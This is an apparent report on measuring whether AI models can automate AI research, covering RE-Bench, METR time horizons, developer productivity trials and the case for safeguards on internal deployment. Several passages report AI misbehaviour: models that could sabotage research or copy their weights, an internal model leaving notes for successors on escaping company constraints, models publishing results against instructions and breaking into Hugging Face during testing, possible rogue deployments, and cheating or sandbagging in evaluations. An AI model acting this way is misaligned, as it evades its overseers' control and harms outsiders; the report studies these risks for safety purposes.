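From February 2026, RE-Bench no longer distinguished the best model from an average expert. Three months earlier, the leading model in the table had failed in more than a third of its runs. Progress was uneven across companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised coding model from early 2026, succeeded in only 25% of its runs, a smaller share than the older GPT-5. RE-Bench has only seven problems, so a few of them can account for a large difference between models.

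Gemini 3 Pro beat the reference solutions on average but succeeded in only 35% of single runs. Best-of-k scoring, which counts only the best of several attempts, explains most of the difference. If a model had a 35% chance of success on every attempt, at least one of 16 attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. The real chance varies between problems, so the gain is smaller, but an evaluator can still make the same model look weak or strong by choosing how many attempts to count. Google DeepMind's average also covers only five problems, because the company left out the two that need internet access.

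The continuous scores kept rising after that. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a summary of that model's abilities and tests published in February, gives an average of 1.27 in a mode that reasons for longer. On Optimize LLM Foundry, the model cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, half the 94 seconds of the human reference solution. Google DeepMind still judged the model below the level at which the company would look more closely at research automation.

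RE-Bench has no maximum score, so it can keep ranking models after they pass the experts. In a question that opened in June 2025, Metaculus' *When will a score of 1.5 be first reached in RE-Bench?* (2025), 13 forecasters gave a median date of March 31, 2027. Once models have matched the experts, the difference between 1.3 and 1.5 has little bearing on whether they can do a researcher's job, which depends on the work that the benchmark leaves out. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* therefore treats the saturation of RE-Bench, when scores are too high to register further improvement, as an intermediate step, and then estimates the remaining gaps between the benchmark and real work.

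Later scores may also be less reliable than those from 2024. METR published the problems, the experts' results and the agents' runs, so newer models may have learned from them in training. Developers could also have trained on similar tasks. Either would inflate the scores, but a company claiming that its model cannot automate AI research would still have to show that the model fails on comparable new problems.

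### Longer tasks and real workspaces

No single test replaced RE-Bench. METR had already combined it with other tasks to calculate time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. In April 2026, METR published early results from MirrorCode, in which agents completed programming tasks that would take a person weeks, including recreating a piece of software with 16,000 lines of code. MirrorCode has longer tasks and larger codebases than RE-Bench. But like RE-Bench, it has clear scores, because the agent can check its work against an exact specification.

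In July 2026, METR compared people and agents again, this time by money instead of hours. Its "expenditure horizon" estimates how much one can spend on an agent before people become the cheaper way to make further progress. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Comparing by cost avoids giving an agent and a far more expensive expert the same number of hours, although the agent still works alone.

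Other researchers have turned to particular parts of AI development or more realistic settings. *SEAR* (2026), a paper on robotics research agents, describes PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can do the training that turns a basic language model into a useful assistant. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) covers computer science research and development more broadly. *ARE-bench* (2026) puts agents into real researchers' sessions and workspaces, where they have to work with existing code and earlier decisions.

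*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 20, 2026) examines the models' strengths, costs, rate of improvement and limits of judgement. Judgement matters a great deal in choosing research questions but very little in making a kernel run faster.

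## January 2025: The argument for safeguards before public release

RE-Bench can help a company judge whether its model could do AI research, but the company also has to decide when to run such a test. In January 2025, many safety policies relied mainly on tests shortly before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published that month, argued that such tests come too late for the most powerful models.

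Testing before sale works well for products that mainly endanger their users, such as cars, toys and drugs. But a powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company, and METR described three ways this could happen.

The first is theft of the weights, which testing a model before release does little to prevent. A company can end the risks of using a model by switching it off, but somebody can still steal the weights while the company stores them.

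The second risk is misuse by employees. Staff at AI companies often work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request. An employee could use one for a cyberattack, or a few executives could use one to gain power. METR thought society would probably not want a few people deciding in secret how to use such systems.

The third is a model with misaligned goals. During internal use, or even during training, it might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it.

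### What METR proposed instead

METR wanted companies to forecast what a model would be able to do before they trained it, and not to build models whose dangers they could not handle. At a minimum, it wanted them to test a model for dangerous capabilities before using it widely inside the company.

One way to do this is to schedule tests by progress instead of by release date. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends reports at regular intervals, after every set increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), and whenever a model shows an ability on a list drawn up in advance. Company policies offered precedents for testing by compute. OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

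METR also recommended that companies secure their existing weights before developing more powerful models, and monitor how employees and AI agents use their models. It said companies should publish how they decide whether to build a larger model, disclose dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers. METR did not ask them to publish everything, because secrecy about a model gives it some protection from theft.

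These proposals make inability claims harder to establish. A company that tests before public release can test the version it plans to sell, which refuses some requests and has restricted tools. If the danger begins with internal use, the company has to show that the version its staff will use cannot automate AI research, even with access to the company's code and chips, before staff start using it.

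### The argument applied to AI research

In April 2025, Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, examined internal deployment at greater length in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Apollo expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, with weaker safeguards than the public versions. A misaligned system doing AI research could then help build more capable systems in a self-reinforcing loop, and a company could accumulate great power without outsiders noticing. If automation compressed a year of progress into six months, a company that reviewed its safeguards every six months would face a year's worth of change at each review.

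The case for safeguards on research automation in particular has four premises:

1. A developer gains most from a model that can do AI research by using it itself.
2. The developer uses the model before anyone else does, while few outsiders can observe it.
3. The model's work shapes its successors.
4. AI progress can then outrun the work of making AI safe.

If these are true, a check at release comes too late.

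A model that can do AI research is extremely valuable to an AI company, while one that can design a pathogen is of no commercial use to its developer. If the company sells access to the research model, its rivals benefit too, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* warns that companies may hold such models back for this reason.

There is good evidence that companies want to use their models this way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In July 2026, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. It is less clear that companies will keep their best research models to themselves. They still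 sell models that write code, and Anthropic said it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws.

AI companies use their models internally before release, with few observers. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it. The gap may have shortened since GPT-4, but companies often don't disclose how long it is. For example, METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, but OpenAI may have used it internally for longer.

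After an AI model is released, users, researchers, journalists and competitors can notice problems. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that outsiders cannot observe internal use in this way and learn only what a company chooses to reveal. By contrast, nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their plans before they begin trials. In 2026, OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose that an internal model had published results despite instructions to keep them private.

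Kwon and Casper describe a company's internal use of its models as "upstream" of release, because it affects which models the company builds next and how soon. Internal use already has this effect. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex.

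A model's flaws are less certain to pass to its successors. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) worry in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that a misaligned model could corrupt training data, falsify a safety experiment or fail to report bad behaviour in a model it was grading. Transformer, citing Reuters, reported that one internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on getting free of the company's constraints. The notes are evidence that a model may try to influence later ones, but not that it can change what they learn in training.

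The date of the test matters, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company's employees start using a model in January, and the company plans to test it in June and release it in July. In March the model begins writing training data for its successor, and in April the successor's training starts. In June the company finds that the model is far better at AI research than anyone thought, so it cancels the release. Canceling prevents customers from misusing the model, but the successor has already trained for two months on data that nobody checked with the model's real abilities in mind.

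Clymer and colleagues call it "adaptation lag" when safety measures and governments fall behind AI capabilities. They estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If AI progress doubled in speed, a company starting now would have to prepare safeguards for models that would otherwise have been four years away.

This is the most speculative premise. Clymer and colleagues describe two feedback loops that could speed up improvement. Models could find algorithms that make them better at finding algorithms, or generate training data that makes them better at generating data. They are highly uncertain whether either would lead to rapid improvement. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast makes the premise more plausible, but it doesn't show that safety work fell behind, since AI can speed up safety research too. It may help safety research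 less, though, because the agents in RE-Bench did best when they could see a clear score, and a model's trustworthiness is harder to score than a program's speed.

All four premises are empirical. The first two have the most direct evidence, while the third and fourth depend partly on forecasts. The conclusion also depends on a value judgement that a company should not expose members of the public to serious risks without their knowledge. METR's concerns about theft and misuse by insiders don't depend on the last two premises, so they would still justify some safeguards even if research automation turned out to be slow.

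### Which safeguard answers which risk

Clymer and colleagues based their recommendations on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. They set two thresholds as deadlines for having safeguards ready. The first is reached when AI agents do most of a company's research and engineering. They define this as the point at which giving up the agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. A benchmark score can't show whether a company has reached this point, because that depends on how much its staff rely on the agents.

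Agents would cross the second threshold if they could rapidly develop catastrophic capabilities, meaning the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do this quickly, for instance within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training and help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never reach this threshold.

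The table combines their recommendations with METR's.

| Risk | Safeguard | When it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody steals the weights | Security against well-funded attackers and insiders | Before the company develops more powerful models |
| Employees misuse the model | Monitoring of internal use | Before employees start using it |
| The model has abilities nobody expected | Forecasts and early tests | Forecasts before training, tests before widespread internal use |
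| The model sabotages safety research or the training of its successors | Staff who fully understand how the company trains and tests models, and who oversee training data and experimental code | Before agents do most of the research |
| Agents use computing power for unauthorized work | Tools that detect this, and a plan for restricting or shutting down the agents | Before agents do most of the research |
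| Governments learn of new dangers too late | Rapid disclosure to the developer's home government | Before agents can rapidly develop catastrophic capabilities |
| The public cannot judge the company's promises | Published policies, scrutiny by independent experts and protection for whistleblowers | Throughout development |

A sound claim that a model cannot automate AI research would remove much of the need for the safeguards against adaptation lag, but AI companies would still need to protect a model that thieves or employees could use for something else, such as cyberattacks.

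### Objections and replies

**Internal use is easier to watch and reverse.** A company knows who its employees are, can record what they do and can withdraw a model within minutes, but it has much less control over millions of customers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) supports this objection with a case from spring 2026, when the company gave some employees access to a model that could work alone for long periods. After the model took actions that OpenAI had not predicted from its tests, the company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training and its monitoring, and restored limited access. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour when OpenAI replayed earlier sessions with them, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

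But OpenAI could do this because the initial use was limited and monitored, as METR had asked. Some of the effects also could not be undone. In one incident, the model posted a new training method to the public page of the NanoGPT speedrun. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but competitors had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A faster way to train a small model is harmless, but a company could not take back stolen weights either.

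Internal accidents can also hurt outsiders. In July 2026, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Writing in Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared this to a new aircraft crashing during a test flight onto people who weren't passengers. Some safeguards therefore have to be in place before testing starts.

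METR agrees that release tests still prevent a great deal of harm. It says they can stop outsiders from using a company's model for cybercrime and keep knowledge about weapons of mass destruction from spreading widely. It considers such tests probably necessary and objects only to treating them as sufficient.

A policy that relied only on release tests would also let a company avoid the safeguards by never releasing its most dangerous model. In November 2026, Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reported that insiders were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A company can use both kinds of check. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, according to its *Managing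 frontier AI risk* (2026).

**Restrictions slow down safety research too.** This is a serious objection, because safety researchers want to study the newest models and use them in their work. OpenAI tightened restrictions on its research environments after the Hugging Face break-in, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported substantial costs and delays. A significant share of the work on its Astra models was still on hold in August. The monitored models needed about 20% more computing power to run. If those models used half of a company's computing power, its total use would rise by 10%.

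A company can limit the disruption by choosing which work to resume first. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the secured environments. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a hypothetical government project, proposes limiting how much AI may accelerate research while planning how to use automated researchers to improve safety.

Slower safety research can also be worth accepting if restrictions slow other research more. Suppose that AI makes work on more powerful models 2 times as fast, and safety work 1.5 times as fast. If restrictions reduce these figures to 1.4 and 1.3, safety work will make less progress each year but fall behind much more slowly. If they reduce the figures to 1.9 and 1.1, the restrictions will make things worse, because safety work will fall behind faster. The objection is therefore a good reason to choose restrictions carefully, but a weak reason to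 have none. Safety research itself also needs some checks, because its results are worth little if nobody knows whether the model that produced them was trustworthy.

**Rivals may not adopt the same safeguards.** A company that delays using its best model could lose its lead to a less careful competitor, and the world might be no safer. The strength of this objection depends on the safeguard. A company has reasons to adopt strong security and monitoring whatever its rivals do, because security stops them from stealing its work and monitoring protects its research from sabotage. A long pause has no such advantage, so the objection to it is much harder to answer.

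Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure carries a risk. If a company revealed that it had shifted a lot of computing power to internal use, competitors might accelerate their own automated research. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. They also think companies may adopt better practices to be seen as the best in the industry.

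Common rules would reduce the disadvantage of acting alone, and California, New York and the EU have since adopted some that address internal use. Clymer and colleagues, who come from Western institutions and Chinese ones including Fudan and Tsinghua universities, have also agreed on recommendations, but these do not bind any company.

Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's voluntary assessment of their internal AI agents. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, regardless of when companies release models. To get the companies to join, METR let each one redact non-public information and withdraw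 silently before approving what METR would publish about it.

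## 2025–2026: Measuring task length and the speed of real work

A company that tests a model before its staff start using it wants to know how much of their work the model could do. A RE-Bench score is little help, because nobody knows how much of an engineer's week corresponds to 0.6 on seven problems. In March 2025 METR introduced another measure, the time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. In July it published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers did their ordinary work with and without AI. The models of that spring looked far more useful when measured by time horizon than they did in the trial.

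### From timed people to a curve

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. Seven were the RE-Bench problems, and 97 came from HCAST and take between one minute and about 30 hours. They wrote the other 66, which each take a programmer less than a minute, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. A skilled person needs about nine minutes to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, 56 minutes to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and eight hours to make a trading simulator run 30 times as fast.

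METR measured these times by hiring software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks in the same working environment as the agents. It recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for finishing and for finishing quickly. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. The exceptions are the RE-Bench problems, which METR set at eight hours each, and 21 HCAST tasks, whose lengths it estimated because it had no usable human times.

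Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. To these results it fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half for any β. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's results.

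For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, the curve crosses 50% at 59 minutes and 80% at about 15 minutes. Those two points imply a β of almost exactly 1, so the odds of success are h to t. On a two-hour task the odds are 59 to 120, a 33% chance. The chance is 11% on an eight-hour task and 92% on a five-minute task.

The method depends on the time a task takes humans being a good measure of how hard it is for an AI model. It was a fairly good measure in METR's data, where the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success between tasks.

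A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which explains the method, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side. This is a sensible definition of difficulty, but it leaves out whatever a company gains by running many copies of a model on short jobs.

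### Whether half the time is enough

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks a 50% success rate is a low bar. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that the main problem with these models is unreliability, which a chart of tasks they fail half the time doesn't address. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days, so it expects stricter horizons to show a similar trend. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and would be sensitive to a few broken ones. On the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that horizon would be about 36 seconds.

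Marcus is right that 50% is too low for anyone who wants to hand over a job without checking the result. But it may be too high a bar for claims that a model can't do a task. Occasional successes can be enough when somebody picks the best attempt, as in RE-Bench. On the same curve, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 10% chance of success on tasks of nearly nine hours. If its attempts were independent, it would have an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 tries.

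Repeated attempts are less independent than that. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help only with the mixed group. Even so, a developer that wants to argue that its model can't automate AI research should report a time horizon at a low success rate, such as 10%, alongside the two horizons usually reported.

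### Why the intervals widen

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows four of those horizons and a February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 1.8 |
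| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

To find where a curve crosses 50%, an evaluator needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails, but strong models fail few of the available tasks. Suppose that the longest tasks in a set are ten that each take a person 16 hours, and that β is 1. A model that completes five of them has a horizon of 16 hours. If it completes eight, the horizon is 64 hours, and if it completes nine, 144 hours, so one more success more than doubles the estimate. If it completes all ten, these tasks put no upper limit on its ability. METR's curves also use the shorter tasks, so a single result matters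 less, but the uncertainty still grows as models fail fewer tasks.

The lengths of long tasks are also less certain. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

For an inability claim, the upper end of the interval matters more than the middle estimate that is normally quoted, because the developer has to show what the model cannot do. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the interval extended to 66 hours, so the measurement did not rule out a horizon above 40 hours. Even with a true horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1, the model would have completed 23% of 40-hour tasks.

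In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an independent reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the rate of growth is much more certain than the horizons. METR ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. Counting them raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. If METR's human times were all off by the typical difference between two skilled people, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also affect the doubling time.

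### From one hour to 27

Over the six years to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. Growth has been faster since. Using the January 2026 tasks, METR estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. Part of that difference came from the choice of tasks, as GPT-5's estimated horizon was 55% longer on the new tasks than on the old ones.

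*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 20, 2026) gives the latest figures. Time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are now doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

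The faster models' task horizons grow, the sooner a safety margin runs out. The imaginary company at the start of this report had a margin of a factor of 20. That margin would last two and a half years if horizons doubled every seven months, but less than 16 months if they doubled every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated in 2025 that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach it around September 2027.

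METR normally needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, because it has to set up the model, choose the scaffolding, run about a thousand attempts and have people check suspicious successes for cheating. That is far longer than the 24-hour review Anthropic held before its staff used Claude Mythos Preview.

The tasks that models still do badly are also the hardest to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can mark such work, so METR has to pay experts to judge it, and they may disagree.

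This weakness probably stems from how models are trained. Developers have improved them at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training favours the ones that work. This method is much harder to use when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the models' failures on open-ended tasks, and welcomed METR's decision to test models on them.

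By late 2026, models' poor judgement was therefore better evidence of what they couldn't do than any coding test result. But like a low score on RE-Bench, it was stronger evidence that models couldn't fully automate AI research than that they couldn't speed it up. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are getting better at the hard-to-score tasks.

### How well the tasks represent work

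Nathan Witkin makes two of the main criticisms in *Against the METR graph*, an article from January 2026. He argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of its peers. He therefore thinks the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

METR accepts much of the first criticism, and Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. One difference is that few of METR's tasks penalise mistakes. In its defence, METR can cite its finding that models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. It also found similar exponential growth outside software, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. In January 2026 METR published a note in which Thomas Kwa, the original paper's first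 author, responds to misinterpretations and explains the method's limits.

Witkin has a point that the sample is small. The HCAST and RE-Bench times come from 286 successful attempts, and METR's own employees timed the shortest tasks. The bias he suspects is harder to establish. METR says its times are probably longer than an expert would need in their everyday work, because the people it hired had never seen the code before. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours. If contractors typically take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, as they did at METR, a 27-hour horizon corresponds to between 1.5 and 5.4 hours of work by someone who knows the code.

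Data from inside AI companies now allow a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The equivalent figure for Google is about nine minutes. Naam finds that the 80% horizons projected from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times too long.

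The gap is much smaller at a 50% success rate. A logistic curve through the midpoints of OpenAI's two October ranges crosses 50% at a little over two hours, about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. The difference between contractors and maintainers could explain that gap by itself. The curve's β is only about 0.66, so success falls slowly as tasks get longer but is also far from certain on short tasks. For example, an agent can fail a 15-minute task because nobody told it which of two datasets to use, which has little to do with the task's length.

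OpenAI's breakdown by type of work supports this, with large differences in success rates that a single time horizon averages over. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Naam concludes that the popular charts badly mislead people about AI's present abilities. This is a fair criticism of anyone who reads a 27-hour horizon as three days of a researcher's work, but it gives less support to the claim that AI models cannot automate AI research. Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%, and a model that completes nearly half of such tasks alone can save its users a great deal of time.

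### The developer trial

METR's randomised trial measured how quickly people worked when they could use AI, rather than what the AI could do alone.

Sixteen experienced open-source developers took part between February and June 2025. They listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers recorded how long each task took and received $150 an hour. Because the assignment was random, tasks that were easier or better suited to AI should have been equally common in both groups.

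With AI, the work took 19% longer. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so a slowdown was likely but its size was uncertain. The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but they thought it took about 80, so the actual time was about 1.5 times what they believed.

At the time, the best models had a horizon of about an hour on METR's other measure. The two results are easier to reconcile given that this hour was based on how long contractors would take, while the developers in the trial knew their code well. If those developers worked as much faster than contractors as METR's own maintainers did, a one-hour task from the time-horizon set would have taken them 3 to 12 minutes. Explaining such a task to a model and checking its answer could easily take as long as doing it.

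A trial of this kind is closer than any benchmark to what OpenAI's High threshold describes. In mid-2025, a company could have cited the result as evidence that current tools gave experienced engineers little or no uplift, which no score on tasks a model does alone could show. But it would have had to argue that its own staff resembled the trial's 16 open-source developers. Employees of an AI company may be more skilled with the tools, and much of their work, such as running experiments, was not part of the trial.

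The trial also measures only uplift. A company whose engineers worked no faster could still speed up its research if agents ran useful experiments overnight without using anyone's working hours.

### A follow-up that developers avoided

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

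METR considered the data too unreliable to estimate AI's effect, although it thought developers were probably getting more help from AI than a year earlier. Some people read the data as proof of an 18% boost, but Bowley (2026) points out in *METR’s developer productivity research* that METR had not drawn that conclusion.

METR's study ran into problems because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

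This distorts the result. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI makes no difference to 60 of them and halves the time for the other 40, so it would save 20% of the total time. If the developer keeps 20 of those 40 out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of 12.5%. If the developer keeps out all 40, it will measure no saving.

Agents also made speed harder to measure. Several developers started an agent on one task and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not easily say how long the first task had taken. Some also said that when they had agents, they chose different kinds of tasks or wrote more tests and documentation, changes that minutes per task doesn't capture.

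METR thinks the measured speed-up is probably lower than the real one, because the people who gain most from AI are the ones most likely to be missing from the data. An underestimate is the dangerous kind of error for a claim that AI can't do something. The intervals also don't rule out a time saving of 38%, which means working about 1.6 times as fast, even before allowing for the missing tasks. The 2025 trial could support a claim of little uplift in one setting, but the follow-up could not support such a claim for the tools of early 2026. Dubach, comparing the two, observes that the original slowdown can no longer be treated as a finding about experienced developers in general.

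METR has considered several other designs. Giving all developers the same tasks would stop them from holding back the ones best suited to AI, but the tasks would be less realistic than developers' own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would also prevent selection between tasks, but more people would refuse to take part. Short, intensive experiments with higher pay might keep people in the trial, but would cost more. METR also planned to study records of how developers use AI, and to ask them directly.

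### Asking technical workers

In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. They estimated that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable, according to a METR chart reproduced in VibecodedThis's *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*.

A survey avoids the main problem of the second trial because nobody has to give up AI to answer it. Asking about value also accounts for people who use AI to do different or better work, which measuring time alone would miss. But value is harder to judge than time, and the developers in 2025 misjudged even their own time. If the 349 workers overestimated by the same factor of 1.5, the true figures would be between about 1.1 and 1.4. This correction only illustrates how much the results depend on the size of the error, since we have no particular reason to expect the same error a year later, with better tools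 and a different question.

A low answer in such a survey would be fairly good evidence against large uplift, since people who overestimate how much AI helps them are unlikely to report too little help. The high answers METR received could reflect either a real gain or an inflated impression, and a company that wanted to dismiss them would need an independent measurement of its employees' work. The same problem applies to Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, which had by then become part of its case that its models could not automate research.

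## 2025–2026: How OpenAI, Google and Amazon judged their models

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon judged whether their models could automate AI research mainly by testing what a model could do alone. OpenAI concluded that each model it released until November 2026 had not reached the threshold. The most explicit claim of the period that a model could not automate AI research came from METR, an outside organization, in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5. METR also named a level of performance that would have worried it.

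### METR's claim about GPT-5

METR considered three dangers. A model might make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or set off an intelligence explosion in some other way. It might replicate on its own, acquiring money and computers and evading attempts to shut it down. Or it might mislead its evaluators or sabotage AI development, making one of the other dangers more likely later.

METR asked whether modest further development of GPT-5 could be dangerous, since harm can begin before release. It wrote that developers would ideally make such assessments themselves, before or during training, and adapt them to their training plans. METR did not assess GPT-5's alignment or the risks of misuse.

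METR said it would be much less confident in ruling out these dangers if a model had a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, meaning it completed half of the software and research tasks that take a skilled person that long. It would also worry about a model that succeeded 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks that require a lot of background knowledge. The 40-hour threshold was about 17.5 times GPT-5's 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, and the eight-hour threshold was about 19 times its 80% horizon of about 25 minutes.

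A margin that large leaves room for a lot of error. Some of GPT-5's failures were due to faults in the tests, and leaving them out raised its horizon to two hours and 41 minutes. METR's staff also thought that GPT-5 might have done better with a larger budget of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The choice of tasks mattered more. On METR's enlarged set of January 2026, GPT-5's horizon was three hours and 34 minutes, which cut the margin to a factor of about 11, or only 5 at the upper end of the confidence interval, eight hours.

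If horizons doubled every 131 days, as METR estimated in January 2026, an 11-fold margin would last about 15 months from GPT-5's release, or until November 2026. This projection was roughly right, since that month METR estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on another set of tasks, which left a 1.5-fold margin.

METR's claim about research concerned only a tenfold speed-up or an intelligence explosion, so a model that made researchers three times as fast would not have contradicted it.

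A time horizon is misleading if the model deliberately did badly, so METR read GPT-5's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of this reasoning helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. The review also caught many cases of cheating.

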